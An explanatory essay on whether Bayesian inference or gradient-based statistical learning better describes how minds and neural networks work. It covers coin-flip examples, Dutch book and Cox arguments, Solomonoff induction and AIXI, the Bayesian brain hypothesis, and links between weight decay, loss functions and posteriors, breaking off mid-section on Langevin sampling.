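# Bayesian inference or statistical learning: what neural networks show about how minds work

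## Bayesian inference, statistical learning and the question between them

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning in which a learner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. It is named after Thomas Bayes. Richard Price published Bayes's essay on the doctrine of chances in 1763, two years after Bayes died. Statisticians use the method to analyse data, and according to many theories of intelligence, minds carry out or approximate Bayesian inference when they perceive, learn and predict.

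Artificial neural networks seem to learn differently. A network is a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths in small steps to reduce the network's errors, and nobody has to list hypotheses or assign them probabilities. These networks are the most capable learning systems so far, and some writers conclude from their success that gradual error reduction, rather than Bayesian updating, is the core of real minds. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since people use "Bayesian", "statistical learning" and "core" each in more than one sense.

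### Bayes' rule

Suppose a box holds two coins. One is fair and the other lands heads three times in four. Someone takes a coin at random, flips it, and gets heads. Before the flip each hypothesis about the coin had a probability of 0.5, its prior. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true: 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.75 for the biased one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.25 and 0.375, and then divides both by their total, 0.625, so that they sum to one. The results, 0.4 for the fair coin and 0.6 for the biased one, are the posterior probabilities. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and data d:

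P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

A Bayesian forecasts the next flip by averaging over both coins, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, rather than the 0.75 that would come from using only the likelier coin. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. An exact Bayesian learner is a system whose forecasts always equal the posterior predictive for one fixed prior and likelihood. Both must be fixed because a system free to choose even a new prior after each observation could match almost any behaviour.

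The total in the denominator is easy to calculate for two coins, but usually infeasible for the hypotheses a real learner might consider, such as all the possible grammars of a language. Most working "Bayesian" systems therefore use approximations. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, describe the usual methods, which include sampling hypotheses and training a network to estimate the posterior directly.

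### Two senses of statistical learning

In machine learning, and in most of the debate about minds, statistical learning means gradually adjusting a flexible model to reduce its errors on data. Each unit in a simple neural network multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the strength, or weight, of the connection, adds up the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from a target, for instance by squaring the difference. Calculus shows how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent bases each step on one or a few examples instead of the whole dataset. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

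The targets need not come from a teacher. For a language model, the target is the next word in the text. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, says that gradient descent and Bayesian inference differ in what they score. Gradient descent scores the current weights on individual examples and adjusts them slightly, whereas Bayesian inference scores whole hypotheses, and in practice the modeller must first specify the complete set of hypotheses and a prior over them. Rothschild adds that network training can itself have a Bayesian interpretation, so the contrast concerns how people usually build the two kinds of model and may not be fundamental.

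The word "statistical" can also understate what happens in a large network. According to *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the mathematics and code for training a network are nearly identical to those for fitting an ordinary statistical model, but the process behaves more like teaching a student. Mixed data from many sources helps the network where it would hurt a classical fit, and more data and computation can produce new abilities instead of refining old ones.

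Psychologists use "statistical learning" in a narrower sense. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, found that babies could pick out the words in a stream of speech after listening for two minutes. *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* describes the experiment's design. The stream consisted of four invented three-syllable words in random order. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, with a probability of 1. Any of the other three words could come next, so the probability dropped to 1/3 at the end of a word. These drops were the only cue to where words began, and the babies could afterwards tell the words from three-syllable sequences that straddled a boundary. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, stresses that they had no instruction, reinforcement or feedback.

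Infant statistical learning in this sense is an ability, and the experiment doesn't show how babies do it. A learner that used Bayesian inference to find the most likely list of words would pass, and so might a network that learned to predict the next syllable by reducing its errors. Evidence that babies are statistical learners is therefore not evidence against Bayesian inference, though it is easy to mistake it for that because "statistical learning" is also the name of the alternative to Bayesian inference.

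### One coin, two learners

A coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads, tails, heads. What is the probability that the next flip is heads?

The first learner is a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all the possible biases from 0 to 1 and whose prior is uniform, so no bias starts out likelier than another. If the coin's chance of heads is θ, the likelihood of the four flips is θ × θ × (1 − θ) × θ, or θ³(1 − θ). Averaging over all values of θ gives the probability that the next flip is heads, using a formula Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century: one plus the number of heads, over two plus the number of flips. Here that is 4/6, as if the learner had seen one head and one tail before starting. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' forecasts with the results of the same formula.

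The other learner keeps one number, its current estimate, and starts it at 0.5. After each flip it moves a fifth of the way towards the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (outcome − old estimate)

Psychologists call this a delta rule. It is also a simple case of stochastic gradient descent, in which the model is a single adjustable number, the loss is squared error, and each flip triggers one step. After the four flips, the estimate is 0.635. Moving the tail to the front gives the sequence tails, heads, heads, heads.

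| Flips so far | Bayesian, tail third | Delta rule, tail third | Bayesian, tail first | Delta rule, tail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.544 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.693 |

The Bayesian estimate ends at 4/6 either way, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same product. The delta rule ends at 0.693 instead of 0.635, because it gives recent flips more weight and an earlier tail therefore lowers the estimate less. The latest flip has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, then 0.128, then about 0.102, and the starting value has the rest.

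This sensitivity, called order-dependence, is a good test because it requires little knowledge of the system under study. Statisticians call observations exchangeable when their order carries no information, and *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) treats insensitivity to order as a vital requirement on a Bayesian learner in such cases. The requirement holds for any prior over the coin's bias, so a system that fails it cannot be an exact Bayesian learner of a fixed coin, even one with odd starting beliefs.

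The test mostly consists of shuffling earlier trials and measuring how much a model's predictions change. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applied it to a model that predicts people's responses in psychology experiments, reordering the earlier trials in 50 random ways for each prediction. It used two tasks. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of trials was irrelevant. In the other, each trial depended on the previous response. As the tasks required, the model's sensitivity to order was low in the first and high in the second.

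A learner can pass this test by correcting errors, without applying Bayes' rule. If the delta rule's step shrinks as flips accumulate, from 1/3 to 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, its estimates are 2/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 4/6, the same as the Bayesian's forecasts. *Integrating prediction errors at two time scales permits rapid recalibration*, a study of speech perception, makes the general point that Bayesian updating about a constant quantity amounts to a delta rule whose learning rate tends to zero. The delta rule in the table departs from the Bayesian forecasts because its step is constant.

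A failure is also limited evidence, because the coin's bias may change. If it can jump without warning, recent flips are more informative about the next one than old flips are, and a Bayesian who allows for jumps will give the recent ones more weight. In *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) showed that a mixture of a few delta rules approximates one Bayesian solution to such a problem, and that it matched human performance on a prediction task.

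This makes some otherwise clear results harder to interpret. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an automated adviser and judged, after each piece of advice, how likely the next was to be correct. A Bayesian model that assumed constant reliability did badly because it could not give recent advice more weight, as people did. A pair of delta rules, one slow and one fast, fitted best in seven of eight conditions. But the adviser's reliability changed without warning in seven of the eight, so although the finding is evidence against people being Bayesians who assume constant reliability, they may still be Bayesians who expect it to change.

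### Learning in the weights and learning in context

A network can learn in two ways, and either could apply to the coin. Training makes lasting changes to its connection strengths, or weights, which is called learning in the weights. A trained language model can also adapt to examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. If the prompt contains a run of coin flips, for example, the model's forecast for the next flip will usually change. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on a line of work that treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which concept or task the prompt reflects.

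We therefore have to ask separately whether learning in the weights is Bayesian and whether in-context learning is. For learning in the weights, the natural standard is the posterior over weights, the probability distribution that Bayes' rule gives over all settings of the network's weights given the training data. For in-context learning, the standard is the posterior predictive given the examples in the prompt. A network could meet one standard without meeting the other.

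*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a standard variant of stochastic gradient descent. The prompts came from an even mixture of two families of artificial tasks, chosen so that the Bayesian answer had an exact formula. Training reduced the network's error over 200,000 steps and never applied Bayes' rule. Yet once a prompt contained three or four examples, the trained network's forecasts essentially matched the Bayesian answer. The same network could therefore be called a statistical learner because of its training or a Bayesian because of its forecasts.

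Large language models are a less tidy case. A transformer reads its input as a sequence with positions, so nothing guarantees that it will ignore order when it should. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) finds that pretrained models do not in general meet the exact requirements. It replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much worse the model's forecasts are than the Bayesian ones over a whole sequence. A model can break order-indifference and still forecast almost as well. This measure seems more useful for studying approximation, though it is less sharp than the shuffle test.

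### What "Bayesian" can mean

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed analyzing any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes the problem and what would count as solving it. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry it out. Marr used bird flight as an example. Studying feathers alone will not explain it, and the shape of a wing makes sense only once we understand aerodynamics.

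The coin example fits the scheme well. At the computational level, the problem is to predict the next flip starting from a uniform prior, and after three heads and a tail the solution is a 4/6 probability of heads. Several algorithms give this answer. One multiplies a probability curve by a likelihood after each flip, another keeps two counts and divides, and a third is the delta rule with the shrinking step. A computer chip or a person with a pencil could carry out any of them, and nothing in the example rules out a circuit of neurons doing so too.

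Some cases are hard to assign to one level. Griffiths and colleagues analyze a single network unit that sorts objects into two classes by independent yes-or-no features. If its weights are the right differences of log-likelihoods and its constant term includes the log prior odds, its output equals the posterior probability exactly. The unit only adds up its weighted inputs and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1. But adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so it is hard to say whether the unit applies Bayes' rule or merely gives the same answer.

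Three claims go under the name "Bayesian", and the levels help to keep them apart. The first is that learners ought to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. This is an ideal of reasoning, so the case for or against it rests on mathematics and philosophical argument. Experiments cannot refute it, because evidence that people reason badly does not show that the standard is wrong. They can show only how closely a creature or machine follows the rule, and even a good fit may prove little. According to *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, successful Bayesian models of cognition cannot establish that people meet the norm, because the models appeal to approximations.

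Another claim is that a system behaves as if it were performing Bayesian inference, whatever goes on inside it. The relevant evidence is behavioural, mainly comparisons of forecasts with a posterior predictive and tests of order effects. The comparison is a strong test only if the experimenter fixes the prior in advance or measures it separately, and critics have long complained that Bayesian models of the mind can be adjusted to fit almost anything. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) separates the prior from the updating and reports that language models began with skewed expectations about coins, and that most of their departures from the true posterior came from those poor priors rather than from faulty updates.

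The boldest claim is that the system represents priors and likelihoods and combines them by Bayes' rule. Forecasts that match Bayesian ones cannot establish this, as the shrinking delta rule has already shown. *Individual differences in the perception of probability* illustrates the problem for people who estimate probabilities from experience. A delta rule keeps a single best estimate, without a posterior distribution or Bayes' rule, but it might still produce judgements that resemble distorted Bayesian ones. Recordings from brains and measurements inside trained networks provide the most direct evidence about the mechanism.

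Behavioural experiments can also bear on the question if they are rich enough to distinguish rival algorithms. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev suggest having people judge the tilt of a faint pattern under every combination of four priors, four reward schemes and four contrasts. Across these 64 conditions, a model that computes posteriors should predict different behaviour from one that compares the evidence with a threshold. They report that such comparisons have so far favoured models without Bayes' rule for people's confidence in what they see, though they call this result preliminary. In their view, if Bayesian models repeatedly failed such tests, people could still be described as behaving as if they used Bayes' rule, but the description would apply to a non-Bayesian mechanism. Their criterion for a Bayesian mechanism is strict enough to exclude certain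 models that work by sampling or by predictive coding (in which the brain corrects its own predictions of its input), even though the designers of those models meant them as Bayesian.

"Core" is also ambiguous, as Rothschild's distinction between slow training and the fast processing of the finished system shows. It can mean the process that builds a mind or the process that runs in it. Gradient descent builds a language model and then, in ordinary use, stops. The trained model can work through a problem step by step in a way that Rothschild thinks looks much more like reasoning than like conditioning. A theorist who calls error reduction the core of intelligence, meaning the process that builds a mind, can therefore consistently agree with one who holds that the finished mind runs on something close to Bayesian inference.

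## Theories of intelligence that start from Bayesian inference

The Bayesian framework began as a theory of how people should reason. Cognitive scientists only later used it to describe how people do reason, as Rescorla (2024) points out in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*. Theories of intelligence built on Bayes' rule still differ in which of these they address, and the oldest arguments are about how people should reason.

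### Betting and consistency

Suppose someone would buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow for $0.60, and a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry for $0.50. A bookmaker who sells her both takes $1.10 and pays out $1, whatever the weather. If her prices were $0.40 and $0.50, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $0.90 and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. Prices that break the laws of probability always allow a Dutch book. In 1955, two mathematicians independently proved that prices that obey those laws do not.

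The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* examines several further premises needed to get from this theorem to a rule for beliefs. One is that a person's confidence equals the price at which she would buy or sell a bet, although she could refuse to bet. Another is that bets she would accept singly are acceptable together, but someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets and not both. A third is that being open to a sure loss is a sign of irrationality, although the same prices would give her a sure gain if the bookmaker took the other side. The most defensible version doesn't rely on the threat of losing money. In that version, the person with the rain tickets is inconsistent because she values a certain dollar at $1.10, even if she never meets a bookmaker.

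None of this concerns learning, since she could hold consistent prices every day and change them arbitrarily overnight. The philosopher David Lewis devised a second argument to cover that. With the box of two coins, a head should raise her probability for the biased coin from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose she plans to stay at 0.5 instead. Before the flip, the bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

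| The ticket pays | Her price |
|---|---|
| $1 if the coin lands heads and is the biased one | $0.3750 |
| $0.60 if the coin lands tails | $0.2250 |
| $0.10 if the coin lands heads | $0.0625 |

She has now paid $0.6625. If the coin lands tails, she collects $0.60. If it lands heads, she collects $0.10 and sells the bookmaker, for her new price of $0.50, a promise to pay $1 if the coin is biased. That promise cancels her first ticket, so she again receives $0.60 in total and loses $0.0625 either way.

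The bookmaker has to know in advance how the bettor plans to update her probabilities. Bas van Fraassen noticed that the scheme fails against someone who changes her probabilities without a fixed rule, so it shows at most that nobody should plan to update by a rule other than Bayes' rule. The argument doesn't apply to an animal that learns without such a plan. Gallow (2019) adds in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* that the theorems need substantial assumptions about what evidence a person might receive.

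In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked, without appealing to bets, what rules a system for reasoning about plausibility must follow if it is to agree with ordinary logic. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) sets out the requirements. The plausibility of a statement is a single real number, and logically equivalent statements are equally plausible. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and cannot rise when A becomes more plausible. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and how plausible A is given B. Cox's theorem is that any system that meets these requirements, along with some technical conditions, is probability theory, up to a change of scale.

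Critics have mostly objected to using a single number for a degree of belief. Glenn Shafer argued that a single number cannot express ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about life near the star Sirius might give "life" and "no life" a probability of 1/2 each. If she instead lists three possibilities (life, planets without life, no planets) and treats them equally, the probability of life falls to 1/3. Van Horn replies that the two lists reflect different knowledge, because the longer one includes the information that life needs planets.

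Cox's theorem also had a mathematical gap. Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that it fails when there are only finitely many possibilities. One repair requires the possible plausibilities to lie densely along the number line, but Halpern objects in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that this makes the theorem useless for the many AI problems that are finite. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, later derived probability theory for finite sets from four simpler requirements, each of which preserves a property of ordinary logic. Anyone who doesn't accept that a single number can represent plausibility can still reject the conclusion.

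Because these arguments are about an ideal, they don't rule out any observation. They also put almost no constraints on the prior. Someone who starts out nearly certain of something absurd and then updates without error meets both standards.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for all prediction problems. The task is to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, which can encode any other kind of data. The hypotheses are all the computer programs, in some fixed language, that could print such a sequence. Each program gets a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so an extra bit halves the weight. No program in the language can be the beginning of a longer one, which ensures that the weights of all the programs add up to at most one.

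As digits arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for programs that fit and 0 for programs that don't. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight belonging to programs that print a 1 next. Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A program that repeats 01 for ever might be 10 bits long, and one that prints these ten digits followed by endless 1s might be 25 bits long. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 32,768 (2 to the power of 15) times as much weight, so between these two the method strongly favours 0 as the next digit.

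Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff induction handles several old puzzles about induction, including how evidence can support a general law. After a thousand heads, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias will expect another head, but will always give zero probability to the law that every future flip lands heads. Solomonoff's prior gives positive weight to a program that prints 1s (for heads) for ever, so evidence can raise the probability of the law.

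The main result in the method's favour is a limit on its errors. Score each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the digit that appeared. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit and a forecast of 1/8 costs three. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a bound for any weighted mixture of predictors, and with Solomonoff's weights it becomes:

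total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of any one program + that program's length in bits

The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a sum over programs, so it is at least as large as any single program's contribution, which is that program's weight times the probability it gives to the sequence. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the bound. If a 100-bit program generates the data, its loss is zero, and the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total, however long the sequence runs. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

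No computer can carry out the method. Running all the programs in parallel gives better and better estimates of the weights, but some programs keep running without printing anything, and no general procedure can determine which of them will eventually print another digit. Hilary Putnam showed more generally that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, and the predictor loses at least one bit on every digit.

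Sterkenburg distinguishes two ways of reading the bound. On the first, the mixture will converge on the truth if nature produces only computable sequences, but it's hard to see how anyone could establish that about nature. The second, more modest reading is that on any sequence, computable or not, the mixture does almost as well as the best computable predictor. How close it comes depends on the choice of programming language, because switching languages changes each program's length by up to the length of a translator between them. That difference matters a great deal after ten digits, though little after a million. Sterkenburg is therefore sceptical that the method justifies a preference for simple hypotheses, although researchers have recently used it in attempts to explain deep learning.

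Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and return observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI keeps the programs that reproduce its history and gives shorter ones more weight, as Solomonoff did. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan up to some future time, averaging over those programs and assuming that it will keep choosing the best action. It takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the calculation after the next observation.

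Suppose only two programs fit the history. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 5. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. For a single pull, the expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 1.0 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever even though it will probably get nothing. If there were many pulls to come, the first pull would also be useful for showing which program is correct.

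The theory still requires a free choice of programming language, although Hutter calls it "parameterless" in his abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in some languages AIXI will follow an arbitrary course of action indefinitely, because it gives too much weight to a hypothesis on which any departure from that course ends all reward. AIXI can't run on any computer, so it is an ideal too, and no observation of a real mind would contradict it.

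### Yudkowsky's claim about every mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, claimed in his February 2008 essay *Searching for Bayes-Structure* that a physical mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing "something at least vaguely Bayesian". He also claimed that any part of a thought process that helps it find the truth must have "at least a little Bayesian structure". Readers often take him to be making the stronger claim that a mind works only to the extent that it is Bayesian.

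Yudkowsky argues from thermodynamics that accurate beliefs need a source, just as a wheel that keeps spinning needs a power source, even if it is hidden. Suppose a mind starts with no information about some part of the world and later has 10 bits, enough to narrow down that part's possible states by a factor of about a thousand. In between, it must have met evidence and at least sometimes moved its beliefs in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes. Otherwise the information would have come from nowhere, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

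Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive about evidence but much less persuasive about Bayes' rule. The delta rule with a constant step gains information about the coin and usually moves its estimate in the right direction, so it passes his test even though its forecasts aren't Bayesian. His claim is therefore weaker than the claim that minds behave as if they performed Bayesian inference.

Inborn knowledge is a harder case, because a newborn animal can have accurate expectations before it has encountered any relevant evidence. A defender can answer that the learning happened through natural selection. In a simple model of selection, each type's share of the next generation equals its present share times its fitness, divided by average fitness, which has the same form as Bayes' rule. But then the Bayesian process took place in the population over generations, and it need not take place in the newborn's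 mind. The claim does rule out a mind that keeps becoming more accurate about something without any direct or inherited evidence about it, but hardly anyone expects to find such a mind.

The essay doesn't mention neural networks, but Yudkowsky turned to them two days later. In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, Yudkowsky (2008) notes that a network of the right kind is mathematically equivalent to a simple Bayesian classifier, the equivalence that Griffiths and colleagues analyse for a single unit. He guessed that this helped to explain why units with an S-shaped response worked so well. Some designers boasted of not knowing how their networks worked, and he wrote that their approach, "if it works, will turn out to have Bayesian structure". He also expected Bayesians to explain what such networks assume, where they fail and what their learned weights mean. This expectation is riskier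 than the thermodynamic argument, since a network could work well without anyone ever being able to explain it in this way.

### Theories of human minds and brains

Joshua Tenenbaum, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues use Bayesian models to explain how people learn words, concepts and causes from a few examples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the approach as identifying the problem a mind faces, deriving the ideal solution, and comparing it with what people do. The models depend heavily on the choice of prior. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009) used priors defined over different structures to model how people extend a newly learned property from some categories to others. A family tree of species suits an inherited trait, while a causal network suits a disease that spreads from prey to predator. The programme's basic claim, made at Marr's computational level, is that people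 reason as if they were using Bayes' rule, and the encyclopedia treats it as implausible that they explicitly calculate it each time. A particular model with a fixed prior rules out many patterns of answers, but the programme as a whole rules out far fewer, because its advocates don't require people to match the ideal exactly and can revise a prior that fails. Rescorla defends the stronger claim that a Bayesian model's success gives good reason to think it describes real mental states, at least approximately.

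The Bayesian brain hypothesis is a claim about mechanism. In an influential 2004 paper, David Knill and Alexandre Pouget proposed that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions, though they acknowledged that almost no recordings from neurons yet bore on the question. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, trace the core idea to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. The brain combines noisy evidence from the senses with prior knowledge of the environment, and perception is the resulting posterior. Evidence that the brain keeps only a best guess about each quantity, with no record of how uncertain the guess is, would count against the hypothesis. Evidence that perception is "optimal" is a weaker test, because a researcher who chooses the aim afterwards could call quite different encodings optimal. Park and Pillow compare three ways of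 encoding two quantities, which leave uncertainties of 1 and 10, 2 and 7, or 5 and 5. The first minimises the product of the uncertainties, the second their sum, and the third the sum of their squares.

Karl Friston's free-energy principle is broader still and covers anything that maintains itself against disorder. An organism that survives must mostly avoid states that would be surprising for its kind, as a fish avoids dry land. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability of what the organism senses, which is usually too hard to calculate. Free energy is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise. The gap between them measures how far the organism's current beliefs are from the Bayesian posterior. With the two coins, the surprise of a head is −ln 0.625, or 0.470. An observer who still assigns each coin a probability of 0.5 after seeing the head has a free energy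 of 0.490. Moving to the correct posterior of 0.4 and 0.6 lowers it to 0.470, the lowest possible value. An organism can also act to make its sensations less surprising. Under the principle, whatever persists behaves as if it were minimizing free energy, and Friston has said that the principle cannot be falsified. Particular theories derived from it can be tested. Predictive coding, for example, requires signals in the brain that carry the difference between predicted and actual input.

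### Objections and replies

Critics have long complained that exact Bayesian inference takes too much calculation. Fifty possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in more than a quadrillion ways, and each additional cause doubles that number. Some problems have structure that faster methods can exploit, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in networks of related variables is NP-hard, so no method is expected to solve every case quickly. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard.

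The usual reply is that minds need only approximate Bayesian inference well enough for the problems they meet. They might do this by sampling, considering a few hypotheses drawn according to their probability. Sampling can also explain some errors. When people should think an answer 70% likely, they often give it about 70% of the time instead of every time, which is what they would do if they based each answer on a single sample from the posterior. The reply works best when a theorist specifies the approximation in advance, so that it predicts particular mistakes. Otherwise it applies too broadly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a neural network that solves an inductive problem well is likely to be approximating Bayesian inference, because Bayes' rule gives the optimal solution. If "approximating" only means doing well, no successful learner could be a counterexample.

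A different problem arises when the truth is missing from the list of hypotheses. Suppose the Bayesian who considers only the fair coin and the 0.75 coin meets one that lands heads 60% of the time. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds in favour of the fair coin are more than 500 trillion to one. The Bayesian is almost certain, wrongly, that the coin is fair and forecasts a 50% chance of heads from then on. More data of the same kind will strengthen this false belief.

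Sterkenburg's bound helps somewhat here because it holds on every sequence, whether or not the truth is on the list. With equal priors on the two coins, the Bayesian's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better coin. But over those 1,000 flips, even the fair coin loses about 29 bits more than a forecast of 0.6 would have, and the gap keeps growing. The bound only guarantees that the Bayesian will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis on the list, so the natural remedy is a longer list. Solomonoff's list includes every computable hypothesis, but this makes it uncomputable.

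Bayes' rule doesn't explain where a real mind's hypotheses come from. It can only redistribute probability among hypotheses that already have some, so one that starts at zero stays there. Bayesian modellers have built systems that look much less restricted. Hierarchical models learn their priors from data by placing a further prior over the possible priors. Other models allow an unlimited number of categories. Still others define a small language whose expressions are the hypotheses, so a modeller can specify infinitely many without listing them.

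In all these models, the modeller fixes the outermost hypothesis space before learning begins. Defenders can reply that every learner is limited by what it can represent, which seems right. But being able to express an idea in a language is very different from having had the idea. A learner with limited time must search the space, and Bayes' rule scores the hypotheses without determining which to try next. Sampling methods include rules for proposing hypotheses, but many different rules lead to the same posterior if they run long enough. Since a mind has to stop sooner, the choice of rule can determine what it ends up believing.

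## Mathematical links between gradient training and Bayesian inference

The loss that gradient descent reduces is usually a negative log probability. Researchers have used this fact to connect training with the posterior over a network's weights, although gradient descent never applies Bayes' rule to them. Some of these connections are exact but weak, while the stronger ones depend on assumptions that ordinary training does not meet.

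### Loss functions as probabilities

Networks that choose among categories, including language models, usually train on cross-entropy loss. This is the log loss from Solomonoff's bound, summed over the training examples and usually taken with natural logarithms. If the examples are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities the network gave to the correct answers. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the likelihood. The weights with the lowest cross-entropy therefore make the data most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. Minimizing squared error also gives the maximum likelihood estimate when the targets are modeled as having Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

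The prior comes in through weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It amounts to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, set out the Bayesian reading. A Gaussian prior centred on zero is proportional to exp(−λw²/2) for each weight w, so minus its logarithm is the penalty plus a constant. Adding the two parts together gives

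cross-entropy + penalty = −ln(posterior) + constant

A network with a single weight w can estimate the probability of heads for a coin that landed heads, heads, tails, heads. Its estimate is 1/(1 + e^−w), which is 0.5 when w is zero. Minimising the cross-entropy alone gives 0.75, the observed frequency. Adding a penalty on the weight, with strength λ = 1, lowers the estimate to about 0.62, because the penalty acts as a prior that makes values near 0.5 more probable. More flips would weaken the prior's influence, since each flip adds to the cross-entropy while the penalty for a given weight stays the same.

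Training with weight decay thus seeks the single most probable setting of the weights. This equivalence is exact, though gradient descent may stop before it reaches the best setting, or get stuck at one that is better only than those nearby. Statisticians can interpret most common losses and penalties in the same way, so the equivalence is hardly evidence that a network is Bayesian.

### The best hypothesis and the average

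Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first implies that the answer to a question is yes, and the other two imply no. A learner that uses optimisation to find the most probable hypothesis, and keeps only that one, will answer yes. A Bayesian averages the predictions of all three hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The resulting posterior predictive gives yes a probability of 0.4 and no a probability of 0.6, so the Bayesian will answer no.

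The difference hardly matters when nearly all the posterior probability lies close to one setting, as it usually does for a simple model with plenty of data. But large networks can have more weights than training examples, and many settings may fit the examples equally well but give different predictions for new inputs.

The peak also depends on how we describe the weights. With a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads, the posterior after the four flips peaks at 0.75. If we use the logarithm of the odds instead and convert the prior to that scale, the peak moves to a 0.667 chance of heads. It moves because the posterior is a density, or probability per unit of length, and changing the scale stretches some regions more than others. The posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.667 on either scale.

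Smith and Le avoid this problem by comparing the total posterior probability around each minimum of the loss, which they call the evidence for that minimum. This total depends on the minimum's breadth as well as its depth. If two minima in a one-weight model are equally deep but one curves upwards 100 times as sharply, the sharper one is a tenth as wide and has about a tenth of the probability. With many weights these factors multiply, so a broad minimum can have far more probability than a slightly deeper narrow one.

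### Adding noise to gradient descent

A physicist's equation for particles jostled by a fluid, the Langevin equation, turns gradient descent into a method of sampling from the posterior. Let U be the loss plus the penalty, summed over all the training examples. Each update moves a weight downhill and then adds a random Gaussian kick:

change in w = −(step size) × (slope of U) + noise with variance 2T × (step size)

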